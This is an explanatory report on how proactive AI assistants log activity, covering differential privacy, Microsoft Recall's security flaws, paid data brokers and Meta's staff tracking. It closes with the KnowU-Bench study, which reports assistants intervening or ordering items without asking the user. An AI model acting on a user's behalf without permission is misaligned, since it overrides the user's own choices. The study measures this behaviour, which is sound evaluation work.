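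With careful accounting, the total can grow more slowly than this. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) reports an experiment with three participants in which ε was 0.11 after one round of training and 0.36 after ten.

### How large ε is in practice

To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits how much any one person's gradient can change it and adds noise to the sum of the gradients. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how Google combined this with secure aggregation. The strength of the protection depends on ε, and companies have chosen very different values for it.

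Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes speech, and Google wants to know what people use it for. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system that uses an AI model to sort transcripts into topics and sends Google only noisy totals, with a user-level ε of 1. The transcripts come only from people who have turned on "Improve for everyone" in their settings. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) gives ε values of about 8 for Apple's iPhone keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 US census.

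The last column of this table shows the most an observer could learn about one person after starting with a 2% suspicion, leaving δ aside.

| Use | ε | e^ε | Highest chance the observer could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Recorder topics | 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| Randomised response example | 1.1 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Apple's keyboard | about 8 | about 3,000 | 98% |
| 2020 US census | about 17.14 | about 28 million | over 99.99% |

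These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker would usually learn much less. The systems also differ in what they count as one person's contribution and over what period, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, at an ε of 8 the formal guarantee rules out very little, and any real protection comes from the difficulty of carrying out an attack.

*Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that an ε of 1 or less gives strong privacy. Developers often exceed this because the added noise makes their models less accurate. The cardiovascular study used an ε of about 13.4 and reports that its predictions were typically no better than guesses when ε was below 1. A keyboard with hundreds of millions of users can use a small ε with less loss of accuracy than a hospital can, because the noise is spread over far more people.

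Even a small ε doesn't hide facts about groups. If a model learns that people who visit clinics on Thursdays often look for new jobs, a company can apply this to the schoolteacher even if her data was never in the training set. Differential privacy also can't be applied to the suggestions themselves, because a useful suggestion depends heavily on her own log, and differential privacy would require it to be almost the same without that log. The noise can protect her contribution to a shared model, but the music app will still learn that she is probably at the gym.

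### When the data does go to a server

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that raw data such as typing stayed on each person's phone. Federated learning at Google can no longer be assumed to work this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system, now used for Gboard, in which phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form.

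The servers process it inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read. Before uploading, each phone attaches a list of the programs that may use its data. A separate sealed service holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs. Google publishes the programs and the lists in a public log, so outsiders can check what the servers may do with the data and whether they add the promised noise. The keys also expire, although Daly and colleagues describe this limit as best-effort.

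The new system has advantages over the old one, which gave phone owners no way to check what happened on the server. The old system also made phones calculate the gradients, which limited model size. Because the server now has all the data before training starts, it can schedule each person's contributions evenly. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's models became more accurate with a smaller ε.

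But the raw data now leaves the phone, and its safety depends on the sealed processors, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge have known weaknesses. In 2024, Google redefined federated learning in terms of privacy principles rather than where the data is. Someone who remembers the older explanation and reads on a help page that a feature uses federated learning may believe that her typing never leaves her phone. Gboard users can opt out, but few will know that the term's meaning has changed.

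Some of Google's proactive features already use the cloud. Magic Cue sends some of its work to Private AI Compute, a sealed cloud service that runs larger models than a phone can, for what Google calls "more timely suggestions". 9to5Google reported that owners can turn on a log of when their phone contacts the service, but they have to enable Android's developer options first. Until now, the service has erased everything at the end of each task. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google intends to let it keep a lasting memory of each user, encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold.

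Cloud processing could bring proactive assistants to cheaper phones such as the Galaxy A57, which can't yet run Contextual Suggestions. But a record of the schoolteacher's Thursdays would then be stored in a data centre, and Google could no longer promise that her data never leaves her phone.

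## Microsoft Recall, a local log under attack

Microsoft's Recall runs on Windows PCs rather than phones, but it is relevant here because it keeps a detailed activity log on the owner's device, and outside researchers have attacked that log and published the results. Their work shows that someone else can take people's data even when a company keeps its promise not to collect it.

Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, and software on the PC reads the text in each image. The owner can find something she saw by describing it. If our schoolteacher remembers a job advert but not the website, she can type "deputy head, near the coast" and see the page as it looked. Recall doesn't suggest a next step, but a proactive assistant could learn from records like these. At the launch, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described Recall as a step towards machines that reason about "our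 intent and our surroundings", according to ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers*.

With each screenshot, Recall can save the time, the window's title and how long the owner spent in each app, according to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). At one screenshot every five seconds, Recall would take 2,520 in three and a half hours, about as many as an average FingerTip volunteer supplied in a month.

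### The version that never shipped

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models and went on sale on 18 June. The company promised to encrypt Recall's screenshots and keep them on the PC. Researchers who tried an early copy soon found that the encryption gave little protection once the owner had signed in. Windows encrypted the whole disk, which stops a thief who can't sign in, but it decrypts files for any program the owner runs after signing in. The database of text from the screenshots had no protection of its own.

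Security researcher Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall, a tool that extracted Recall's log. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that anyone with an account on the PC could access every other user's screenshots without administrator rights.

Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, tested an infostealer on Recall. Infostealers are a common type of malware that copies valuable data and sends it to criminals. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the malware had stolen the Recall data. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who reported Beaumont's test, observed that malware now needed to find only one file.

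Microsoft responded in early June by announcing, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), that Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on, and that she would have to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face or fingerprint, to see her log. On 13 June it postponed the public release and offered Recall first to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Kobie reports in *Microsoft is doubling down on Windows Recall* that the date then slipped to October and again to November. Britain's data protection regulator said it would continue to assess the product.

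### The redesign

Microsoft published a new design that September. It works like this:

1. The owner turns Recall on and registers her face or fingerprint.
2. The PC encrypts each screenshot with its own key.
3. An enclave guards the keys. This is an area of memory that software running beneath Windows walls off, even from the PC's administrators. (Android's Private Compute Core relies on Android itself for its isolation.)
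4. When the owner wants to search, she signs in again. The enclave runs the search, decrypts the results and passes them out so that the Recall app can display them.
5. After a while the permission expires, and she has to sign in once more.

The fourth step is the weak point because the Recall app must receive readable screenshots to show them to the owner, yet it runs outside the enclave and Microsoft's design classes it as untrusted. However, Microsoft wrote that the expiry in the last step restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when the owner signs in.

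Microsoft also added a filter to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the log. gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (December 2024) described tests of a preview version. The filter worked at two online shops, but Recall saved card details that the tester typed into web forms made for the test. Owners can also exclude particular websites. However, Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of an excluded site can still show up, for instance in the browser's history, so our schoolteacher could exclude a job site and still find its name in her log.

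Microsoft released Recall to the public in April 2025, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that users had to opt in explicitly. Owners in the EU had to wait longer, according to heise online's *Microsoft*. Recall now handles consent better than Contextual Suggestions, which Google turns on by default. Recall's log is also far more revealing, so Microsoft should at least ask users first.

### Hagenah's second finding

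Hagenah, an executive director at the Zürich financial infrastructure company SIX Group, went back to the redesigned Recall in 2026. He found that when the owner signs in and Recall decrypts her data for display, other software running under her account can read it. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026), that software needs no administrator rights and doesn't have to break the encryption. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reported that even without a sign-in, the software could get the most recent screenshots and some details about the log, or delete the log.

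Hagenah sent Microsoft his findings on 6 March. Microsoft decided that this was not a vulnerability and closed the case on 3 April, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. David Weston, a vice-president for security at Microsoft, said the software had not crossed a security boundary or gained unauthorised access. He added that the time limit on each sign-in and the limits on repeated requests restrict what malicious software can do.

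This answer reflects an old decision about Windows. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Windows deliberately lets programs interact with one another, and that antivirus software depends on this. If a program runs under the schoolteacher's account, Windows treats it as acting for her. So if software reads her log after she has signed in, Microsoft considers that she has allowed it, even if she doesn't know the software is there.

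Hagenah replied that his tool creates exactly the situation the design was supposed to restrict. He called the enclave "rock solid" but objected that Recall sends decrypted data to a part of Windows without similar protection. "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall," he wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

Microsoft is probably right by its own definition of a vulnerability. But once the schoolteacher has opened Recall, malware on her PC can read her log, contrary to what Microsoft's remark about riding along would have led her to expect. The time limit may not help much, because Windows Central reported that the access can last long after she stops using Recall.

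PC Gamer suggests that a complete fix would mean rebuilding the foundations of Windows. A partial fix looks easier, because Microsoft already runs the background service that fetches Recall's results as a protected process, the safeguard it uses for antivirus software, and could try to protect the display the same way.

A better argument for Microsoft is that malware running under someone's account can already do serious harm, such as reading her files and watching her screen. But Recall also exposes what she did before the malware arrived. Malware would normally have to stay hidden for about eight weeks to see eight weekly visits to the clinic's website. With a Recall log, it could see the previous eight on the day it arrived.

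### Recall since the dispute

Tech Brew expected no fix. But early in 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name.

In October 2026 reporters found that Microsoft is testing Project Pantheon, a Windows 11 app that could succeed Recall. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes it as a searchable memory containing only what the owner chooses to save. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* adds that the app is now called Context Vault and that people will have to install it from Microsoft's store, whereas Recall is built into Windows.

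This is much better data minimisation, and malware that got into the vault would find far less. But it would be a poor source for a proactive assistant, because routines consist mostly of things people don't think worth saving, such as a regular soup order.

Other developments go the opposite way. Windows Central's *Microsoft plans to revamp Recall in Windows 11 with these new features* describes an option to export Recall data to other companies' apps and websites, where Microsoft's encryption no longer protects the exported copy. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT on the Mac an optional memory of what the owner does on the computer. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compares this memory to Recall.

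### Who can still get at a local log

Microsoft says that Recall sends it no screenshots. If so, neither a thief who breaks into Microsoft's servers nor a curious employee will find any there. Mass theft would also be harder, because someone who wants many people's Recall logs has to attack their PCs, whereas the hackers who breached Gravy Analytics had to attack only one company.

However, attacking PCs in bulk is easier than it sounds. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (2024), Beaumont points out that criminals use software to collect data from many machines automatically, then sell the data in online marketplaces.

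A partner who knows the schoolteacher's PIN could probably open her Recall timeline without malware and scroll through what she did in the evenings. Recall requires a face or fingerprint to set up, but afterwards it accepts a PIN as a fallback, so that a broken sensor doesn't lock the owner out. Many couples know each other's PINs, and encryption doesn't stop somebody who signs in as the owner.

Employers have limited power over Recall. Microsoft says that a company's IT staff can block it but can't turn it on for an employee, and that administrators can't view another user's screenshots. On work PCs, Recall is off until the employer allows it, and then each employee decides whether to use it, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by the Swedish firm Assured. But whoever manages a PC can usually install software on it, and software that runs under the employee's account is in the position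 Hagenah described. A manager can also ask to see the log.

Courts and police are harder to keep out. If a company holds the log, they can ask the company for it, and the device's owner may never find out. If the log is local, they generally have to go to the owner or take the device, so she is more likely to know and can get advice. She may still have to comply. In Britain, police with the right authorisation can order someone to hand over a password, and refusing is a crime. If the schoolteacher brought a claim for unfair dismissal, the tribunal could order her to disclose relevant records, and the school's lawyers might argue that these include a log of job searches made on the premises at ten past five.

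The best protection here is to keep screenshots for only a short time. Recall lets users choose how long to keep them, and nobody can make a user hand over a screenshot that the PC deleted months ago. Users should set this limit before any dispute begins, because deleting records during one can count against them.

### Apps that refuse to appear

Turning Recall off keeps a user's own PC from recording her messages, but the PCs of the people she writes to may still record them. Those people may have turned Recall on without considering her, and she has no way to find out whether it is on.

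In May 2025, the private messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by default on Windows 11 because of Recall, according to jlund (2025) in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. Signal marks its window as protected content, as Netflix does to stop people from copying films, and Recall doesn't store protected content. Signal said that even the redesigned Recall put private messages at risk, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option*. The web browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard have since added ways to block Recall too.

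The default matters because a sender's privacy depends on a setting in the recipient's app, which the sender can't change. If the schoolteacher messages a friend about the clinic, her words are safe from Recall only if the friend's copy of Signal blocks it. The default protects her even if the friend never looks at the settings, though the friend can still switch it off or photograph the screen. It also prevents the friend from taking an ordinary screenshot of a threatening message without changing the setting first. Signal complained that people shouldn't have to give up accessibility to get privacy.

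Most bystanders aren't protected by an app like Signal. Beaumont gives the example of a company whose customers' details appear on PCs that run Recall. Hackers could collect those details from the PCs without breaking into the company, and the public would still blame the company. Similarly, if teachers view pupils' records on PCs that run Recall, hackers could steal the records even if the school's own database is secure.

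### What carries over to phones

Phones separate apps much more strictly than PCs do. Android runs each app under its own identity, so an app can't ordinarily read another's memory or private files, even though the same person installed both. iOS has a similar rule. A malicious torch app on the schoolteacher's phone therefore couldn't do what Hagenah's software did on a PC.

But it could ask her for accessibility access and then probably read her log whenever the phone displayed it. Apps can block screen capture on phones as well, at least in part. Signal's *Screen Security* describes an Android setting that blocks screenshots on the user's own phone. Accessibility services can't capture secure windows either, so a protected message wouldn't appear in the screenshots of a research logger like FingerTip's, although the logger might still pick up the text by other means.

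On a phone, threats that don't involve software are at least as serious as those that do, because other people can often get hold of the device. A partner who knows the PIN or an officer with a court order doesn't need to bypass the isolation between apps to read the log.

A proactive assistant has one advantage over Recall, which is that it doesn't have to display its log. Recall must decrypt old screens to show them to its user. An assistant only has to show a suggestion such as "Order soup?", so software that reads the screen at that moment learns one habit instead of two months of evening activity. But if the log is never displayed, the user can't check what is in it. A list of learned routines, each with a delete button, would let her see most of what matters without opening the underlying records.

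## Logging people for pay, or as a condition of work

Someone who leaves Recall off loses only a search tool. Refusing is harder when people are paid monthly to be logged, and harder still when logging is a condition of their job. From 2016, Facebook (now Meta) paid people for access to almost everything they did on their phones. In August 2026, the American startup Verb opened a marketplace where people can sell logs of their phone use. In April 2026, Meta began putting a recorder on its American employees' work computers, at first without letting them refuse.

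### Facebook Research

Facebook Research was an app for iPhones and Android phones. Facebook offered people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install it, plus referral fees, according to MacRumors (2019). The news site TechCrunch exposed the programme in January 2019. Facebook admitted that it ran the app to gather data on usage habits, according to an excerpt from TechCrunch's story at Towson University.

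The app set up a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a phone's internet traffic through one company's servers. Most apps encrypt their traffic, so a VPN company can usually see which services a person uses but not what she does there. Facebook had participants install a certificate and grant what press reports called root access, which let it decrypt much of the traffic. Its terms warned that the app would sometimes collect data "even where the app uses encryption" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2019). Facebook also asked some participants to upload a screenshot of their Amazon order history.

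Our schoolteacher, at 34, would narrowly have qualified. An ordinary log of app use would show only that she opened a job-search app at ten past five, but Facebook could probably have seen which jobs she looked at.

Apple had already forced Facebook to remove an earlier VPN app, Onavo Protect, from its store in August 2018. Facebook distributed the Research app outside the store, using an enterprise certificate, which Apple gives companies for distributing apps to their own staff. Apple called this "a clear breach of their agreement", according to Tom's Guide's *Lawmakers, Apple Scold Facebook for Targeting Teens’ Info*, and revoked the certificate. Kelleher (2019) reported in *Google Acts After Apple Slaps Facebook for Data Collection* that Google then disabled the iPhone version of its own similar app, Screenwise Meter. The revocations caused a day of downtime at both companies, according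 to TechCrunch's *Everything you need to know about Facebook, Google’s app scandal* (2019).

Facebook had broken a rule about distributing apps, so Apple could act without deciding whether a 13-year-old, or a parent on her behalf, could meaningfully agree to this kind of access. The security researcher Will Strafach told TechCrunch that most users would be "unable to reasonably consent to this", whatever they signed, because nobody could explain to them how much power they were handing over.

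### The Australian penalty over Onavo

Onavo Protect, a free VPN app, gave Facebook similar data from people who received no money. It was advertised in app stores as a way to keep users and their data safe. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), it collected the names of the apps on each phone, how often and for how long people used them, some of what they did inside them, and the exact address of each web page they visited. An internal document described a sample of users about whom the company could "know nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device". Meta could match the data to a user's Facebook account, although the commercial uses described in the judgment used anonymised totals.

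The companies asked people to accept the terms of service only after they had downloaded the app. The terms were 12 pages long and didn't mention that Meta would get the data, which was in a separate ten-page privacy policy.

In July 2023 the court ordered two Meta subsidiaries, Facebook Israel and Onavo Inc., to pay 10 million Australian dollars each for a breach both had admitted. It dismissed the claim against Meta itself. The ACCC, the Australian consumer regulator that brought the case, said the dismissal resulted from settlement talks. Australians had installed the app 271,220 times during the period concerned, so the combined penalty came to about 74 Australian dollars per installation. The judge put the theoretical maximum penalty at more than 145 billion Australian dollars.

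The companies' store listings broke a law against misleading the public, so a listing that plainly described the same logging would probably have complied with it.

### Verb's marketplace

Verb began as a product of Generation Lab, a company that polls young Americans. In May 2025 it offered people $50 or more a month to put a tracker on their phones, according to Axios' *Gen Z's new side hustle* (2025). The tracker logged what they browsed, bought and streamed. According to The Hustle's *Would you sell your data for $50/month?*, it also logged the apps they used. Verb turned each person's log into a "digital twin", a simulation of that person that clients could question. It had about 1,000 users at the time and aimed for 5,000 by September.

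Verb's clients previously bought answers, but on 6 August 2026 it opened a marketplace where they can buy the data itself. According to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*, a user installs the tracker, switches off any category she doesn't want collected, such as her searches, and sets a price using an estimate from Verb. She can charge more if she shares more. The categories include shopping habits, social media activity and app usage, according to The American Bazaar's *Verb launches marketplace letting consumers sell data to AI companies* (2026).

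Verb told Axios that it excludes passwords, text messages and health data "from analysis", which is a weaker promise than not collecting them. It is also unclear whether health data would include a row showing that our schoolteacher opened her clinic's booking app. To be sure that such rows were excluded, she would have to switch off app usage logging entirely and accept a lower price.

Reports differ on how much control she would have over buyers. International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026) reports that users choose potential buyers, while Axios reports that any company can buy unless the user has excluded it. If Axios is right, she would have to think to exclude her insurer in advance, and even that might not help if the insurer could get the data from another buyer.

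Cyrus Beschloss, Verb's chief executive, expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers, but neither Axios nor The American Bazaar names one. Neither reports any terms on whether a buyer may resell the data, how long it may keep the data, or whether a seller can have it deleted. Those terms matter more than the toggles, because if the schoolteacher switches off a category in October, the tracker should stop collecting it, but a company that bought her September log would still have that month's data.

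At the 2025 rate of $50 a month, a month of logs from 95 people, the number in FingerTip, would cost $4,750, a small sum for a large buyer. Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay people directly for their data struggled to catch on. One reason may be that a single person's log is worth little to a buyer, so individuals can't bargain for much. Users of Vana, a startup that came out of MIT, pool their data and decide together which companies may train on it. That should give them more bargaining power, though the other members could presumably outvote someone who objects to a buyer.

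In September 2025, one such broker, Neon, was paying people 15 cents a minute to record their phone calls for sale to AI companies, or 30 cents if the other person also used Neon. It had reached second place in Apple's American app store. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), a flaw was then found that let users access other people's data, and Neon's servers went offline. Neon could also still record people who had deleted the app when another user called them, unless they had closed their accounts.

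Neon's rates also tempted people to fake data. One commenter suggested that two friends could talk about pretend situations for an hour a day and earn $18 an hour each. A phone log is just as easy to pad. If people open apps they don't need to earn more, an assistant trained on their logs will learn false routines.

### Meta's recorder for its own staff

Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), announced to staff in April 2026, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on American employees' work computers and took occasional screenshots. It ran only in approved apps and websites, according to Roytburg (2026), *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. These included Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*. MCI recorded computer use rather than phone use, but its records resemble FingerTip's and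 serve a similar purpose, training an agent that can operate a screen.

Meta said its models still struggled with simple things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and needed "real examples of how people actually use them". This is plausible, since in the ProAgentBench tests, training on real records improved a model far more than training on synthetic ones. Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist, told TechTarget that synthetic data lacks people's unpredictable reactions, for instance when a window moves. But the need for real examples doesn't explain why Meta had to include nearly all its American staff, even those who objected.

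Meta promised to use the data only for training and not in performance reviews, and said it had safeguards for sensitive content. MCI would show what was on the screen but would not read files or attachments. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, gave short answers to employees who asked for details. Asked what kind of privacy review the project had been through, he replied, "the usual kind?" Gmail was on the approved list, so he suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email at work. On whether employees could refuse, he wrote: "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

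In the same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Many employees reasonably concluded that they might be training their replacements. Meta left its European staff out of the logging. Under European data protection law, an employee's consent rarely counts as freely given.

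*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against MCI by early June. On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) described an internal memo in which Meta promised stronger privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions, and let employees pause the recorder for 30 minutes at a time. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures, and its organisers still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

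Meta paused the recording programme on 22 June because of a data leak. It had learned on 18 June that employees across the company could open data collected through MCI, and its first attempt to fix the problem failed, according to Outlook Business. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

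According to *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*, Bosworth later said that only a few people had access to the original data, but that a researcher working with it had put a processed copy "in a place it wasn't supposed to go". If so, the original store may have been secure, and the failure came when somebody began to use the data for its intended purpose. Training a model usually means copying and transforming the data, so access rules have to cover every copy. The leak also weakened Meta's promise about performance reviews, because a manager who can open an employee's private conversations may remember them at review time, whatever the policy is.

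The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. It had not explained how it had used the data from the first two months, or whether it had trained any model on that data.

| | Facebook Research | Verb | MCI |
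|---|---|---|---|
| Who | People aged 13 to 35 | Anyone who installs the tracker and sells | Most of Meta's US employees |
| What they got | Up to $20 a month, plus referral fees | A price they set themselves | No extra pay reported |
| What it recorded | Nearly all phone and web activity | Categories they leave on | Keystrokes, mouse use and some screenshots in listed apps |
| What they could refuse | The whole offer | The whole offer, a category or a buyer | At first nothing, later 30 minutes at a time |

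### Is consent free when money or a job depends on it?

A person's agreement is good evidence of what she wants only if she could have said no without losing something she was entitled to keep. Meta's staff couldn't say no in April, so Meta notified them without getting their consent. The optional version that Meta has suggested would be better, but an employee who declines might still worry about what her manager will think when the next layoffs come.

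The June exemptions had a similar weakness. Employees had worried about exposing passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. Someone who asks for an exemption because of her visa may have to tell her employer what she wanted to hide. An outside organisation could run the recorder and keep the list of participants to itself, so that managers never learn who refused.

Taivo Pungas, a technology executive, told TechTarget that an opt-in programme would be ideal but that the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Meta would then learn how employees who are more relaxed about logging use a computer. That hardly matters for dropdown menus, but it matters more for a proactive assistant, because people who keep their clinic visits out of a log may have different routines from those who don't mind including them.

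The case against payment is weaker, because a person who turns Verb down is no worse off. Critics can still object that payment has the most influence on the poorest people. Axios called selling data "the new selling plasma", comparing it to Americans selling their blood plasma for cash. A well-paid lawyer will ignore $50 a month, while a student may need it for her phone bill. Over time, companies would have detailed logs of poorer people and few of richer ones. Verb's pricing adds to the pressure because each category the student switches off lowers what she can charge.

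But people also take unpleasant jobs because they need the money, and we don't usually treat their consent as invalid. Governments regulate those jobs with safety rules and minimum ages. Banning the sale of phone logs would cost the student $50 a month and would not stop the apps on her phone from collecting much of the same data without paying her.

Beschloss's main argument for Verb is that companies have taken people's data without paying them fairly, and that users "should know exactly what data they're giving us". Facebook's history gives him some support, since payment at least prompts people to ask what they are selling. The Research participants knew that they were giving up something worth paying for, whereas Onavo's users thought they were getting protection.

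People can know what they will be paid without understanding what they are giving up, though. Facebook's participants knew that they would get up to $20 a month, but if Strafach is right, few of them understood what they were giving in return. A Verb seller can see the categories and the price, but she may know little about what buyers will do with the data later. If the apps on her phone keep silently logging her, selling to Verb only adds another copy of her data.

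Many people who sell their data probably do so even though they dislike being tracked. In a 2023 Malwarebytes survey cited by Axios, 33% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, agreed that they didn't mind websites and apps tracking them, compared with 22% of older people.

On balance, payment alone doesn't make an adult's consent worthless, but it makes the other conditions more important, because someone who needs the money is less likely to refuse bad terms. A broker could accept only adult sellers, name each buyer before a sale, and require buyers to delete the data on request. It could also pay a flat fee, so that sellers lose no money by switching off a category, although buyers would then get less data for the same price. FingerTip's volunteers were also paid, but they decided task by task what to record.

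### People who were neither paid nor asked

This does little to protect bystanders. MCI could run while an employee read Gmail, so a screenshot could include a message from her sister, who doesn't work for Meta and couldn't sign the petition. Employees also asked how Meta would avoid capturing the personal details of people who use its products. Pausing MCI for 30 minutes protects these people only if the employee remembers to do it in time.

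Neon's stated rule was better than Meta's. It promised to record only its own user's side of a call unless the other person was also a Neon user, in which case it paid both. Malwarebytes doubted that the app could reliably separate the two sides, and one side alone can reveal a good deal about the other person ("I'm so sorry, when is the operation?"). Still, requiring the other person's agreement before recording their words is the right principle, and a screenshot recorder can't easily follow it because it captures everyone's words at once.

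Companies can also sell records long after people wrote them. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), firms that help failed startups close down now sell the startups' code, emails and Slack chats to AI developers. One founder expected about $15,000 for his company's workspace data. In August 2026 Google agreed to pay $10 million for the data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier. The data included 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 176,000 employee records, so the price is less than two cents a message. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. Google is paying for the company's assets, but staff wrote most of the messages, and some may be complaints from passengers.

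How much a log reveals about bystanders depends mainly on whether it records content. A list of app names and times shows that our schoolteacher opened a messaging app at 22:15, but not who wrote to her or what they said. Verb's exclusion of text messages therefore benefits her friends as well as her, provided the tracker never collects the messages.

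## Tests of whether assistants ask before acting on what they know

The consent procedures so far have covered recording, copying or selling a log. An assistant needs further permission to act on it. Our schoolteacher may agree to let her phone record what she does on Thursdays without agreeing to let it buy her soup. Her consent to collection covers many later uses, most of which she can't foresee. If the assistant asks before each order, she approves only that order, and she can see the dish, the price and the address before she answers.

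A user can give standing permission for a specific action and withdraw it later, for example by telling the assistant to order soup every Thursday unless she cancels. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026), a paper on proactive phone assistants, recommends letting users choose which data the assistant may read, limit the number of suggestions per day, and turn off suggestions in one app while still being able to give commands.

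Asking before acting matters because assistants' guesses are often wrong. The best model that Yang and colleagues trained for FingerTip was wrong about three times in four.

### KnowU-Bench: act, ask or stay silent

In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on an emulated Android phone with 23 apps. In 42 general tasks, the instruction spells out what to do, such as calling a named contact. In 86 personalised tasks, it leaves something out, as in "order lunch for me today". In 64 proactive tasks, there is no instruction to carry out. The model gets the time, the place and the state of the phone, and must decide whether to act.

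The tasks involve four fictional users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each has a profile of habits and preferences. A language model wrote a log to match each profile, and people checked it. GPT-4o plays the user and receives the profile. The assistant being tested receives the log but not the profile, so it has to work out what the user likes from past behavior, or ask.

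Each log entry gives a time, a place and a sentence about what the user did. In one, the researcher orders Kung Pao chicken without peanuts at 7:30 p.m. from a numbered room in a named building. This reveals much more than a location category and an app name would, including a possible allergy.

In the main test, the models received the user's complete log, including irrelevant entries. Some models run on their makers' servers, so a developer using this design in a real assistant would send another company the user's whole history, even for a task as small as ordering lunch. Chen and colleagues also tried supplying only the entries that a search picked out as relevant. The success rates of three small models changed by less than five points, a difference that could be due to chance with 150 tasks. Data minimisation may therefore have little effect on success rates at this stage too, though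 they did not report this comparison for the strongest models.

### How the benchmark scores consent

On a proactive task, the model can act at once, propose an action and wait for an answer, or stay silent. GPT-4o plays the user and accepts or refuses any proposal. Chen and colleagues report how often the model steps in when it should (the Act rate), holds back when it should (the Silent rate), and gives up after a refusal (the Stop rate).

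None of these rates measures whether the model asked first. A model can order coffee without asking and pass if the hidden profile lists coffee as a habit at that time and place. The benchmark in effect treats a habit as permission, which is reasonable for switching off a weekend alarm but less so for spending money. The schoolteacher may order soup every Thursday and still want to decide each time, because a friend might have invited her to dinner. A model that never asks also never gets a refusal, so it can't do badly on the Stop rate.

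The table combines the easy and hard tasks that Chen and colleagues report separately. The last row is an estimate.

| Model | General | Personalised | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 44% | 69% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 28% | about 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48% | 14% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 5% | 66% |
| A program that never does anything | – | – | about 63% |

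The small Qwen3.5-9B model almost matched Claude on proactive tasks, although it failed nearly all the personalised ones. It probably did well on the proactive tasks because the right response was often to do nothing. Claude's Act rate of 70.8% corresponds to 17 out of 24 tasks, which would leave 40 that a program could pass by doing nothing. Most of the models did no better than such a program, and Claude's lead of four tasks could be due to chance.

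### Errors in each direction

Chen and colleagues sorted Claude's failures by hand, and their percentages correspond to 20 failed proactive tasks. Claude stepped in when it shouldn't have in 12, failed to act when it should have in four, got stuck in an app's screens in three, and acted after a refusal in one.

The model intervened in about 30% of the tasks where it should have stayed silent, and failed to intervene in about 17% of those that called for action. Daily life has far more moments that call for silence. If a phone considered 20 moments a day and only one called for help, a 30% error rate would mean about six unwanted interventions.

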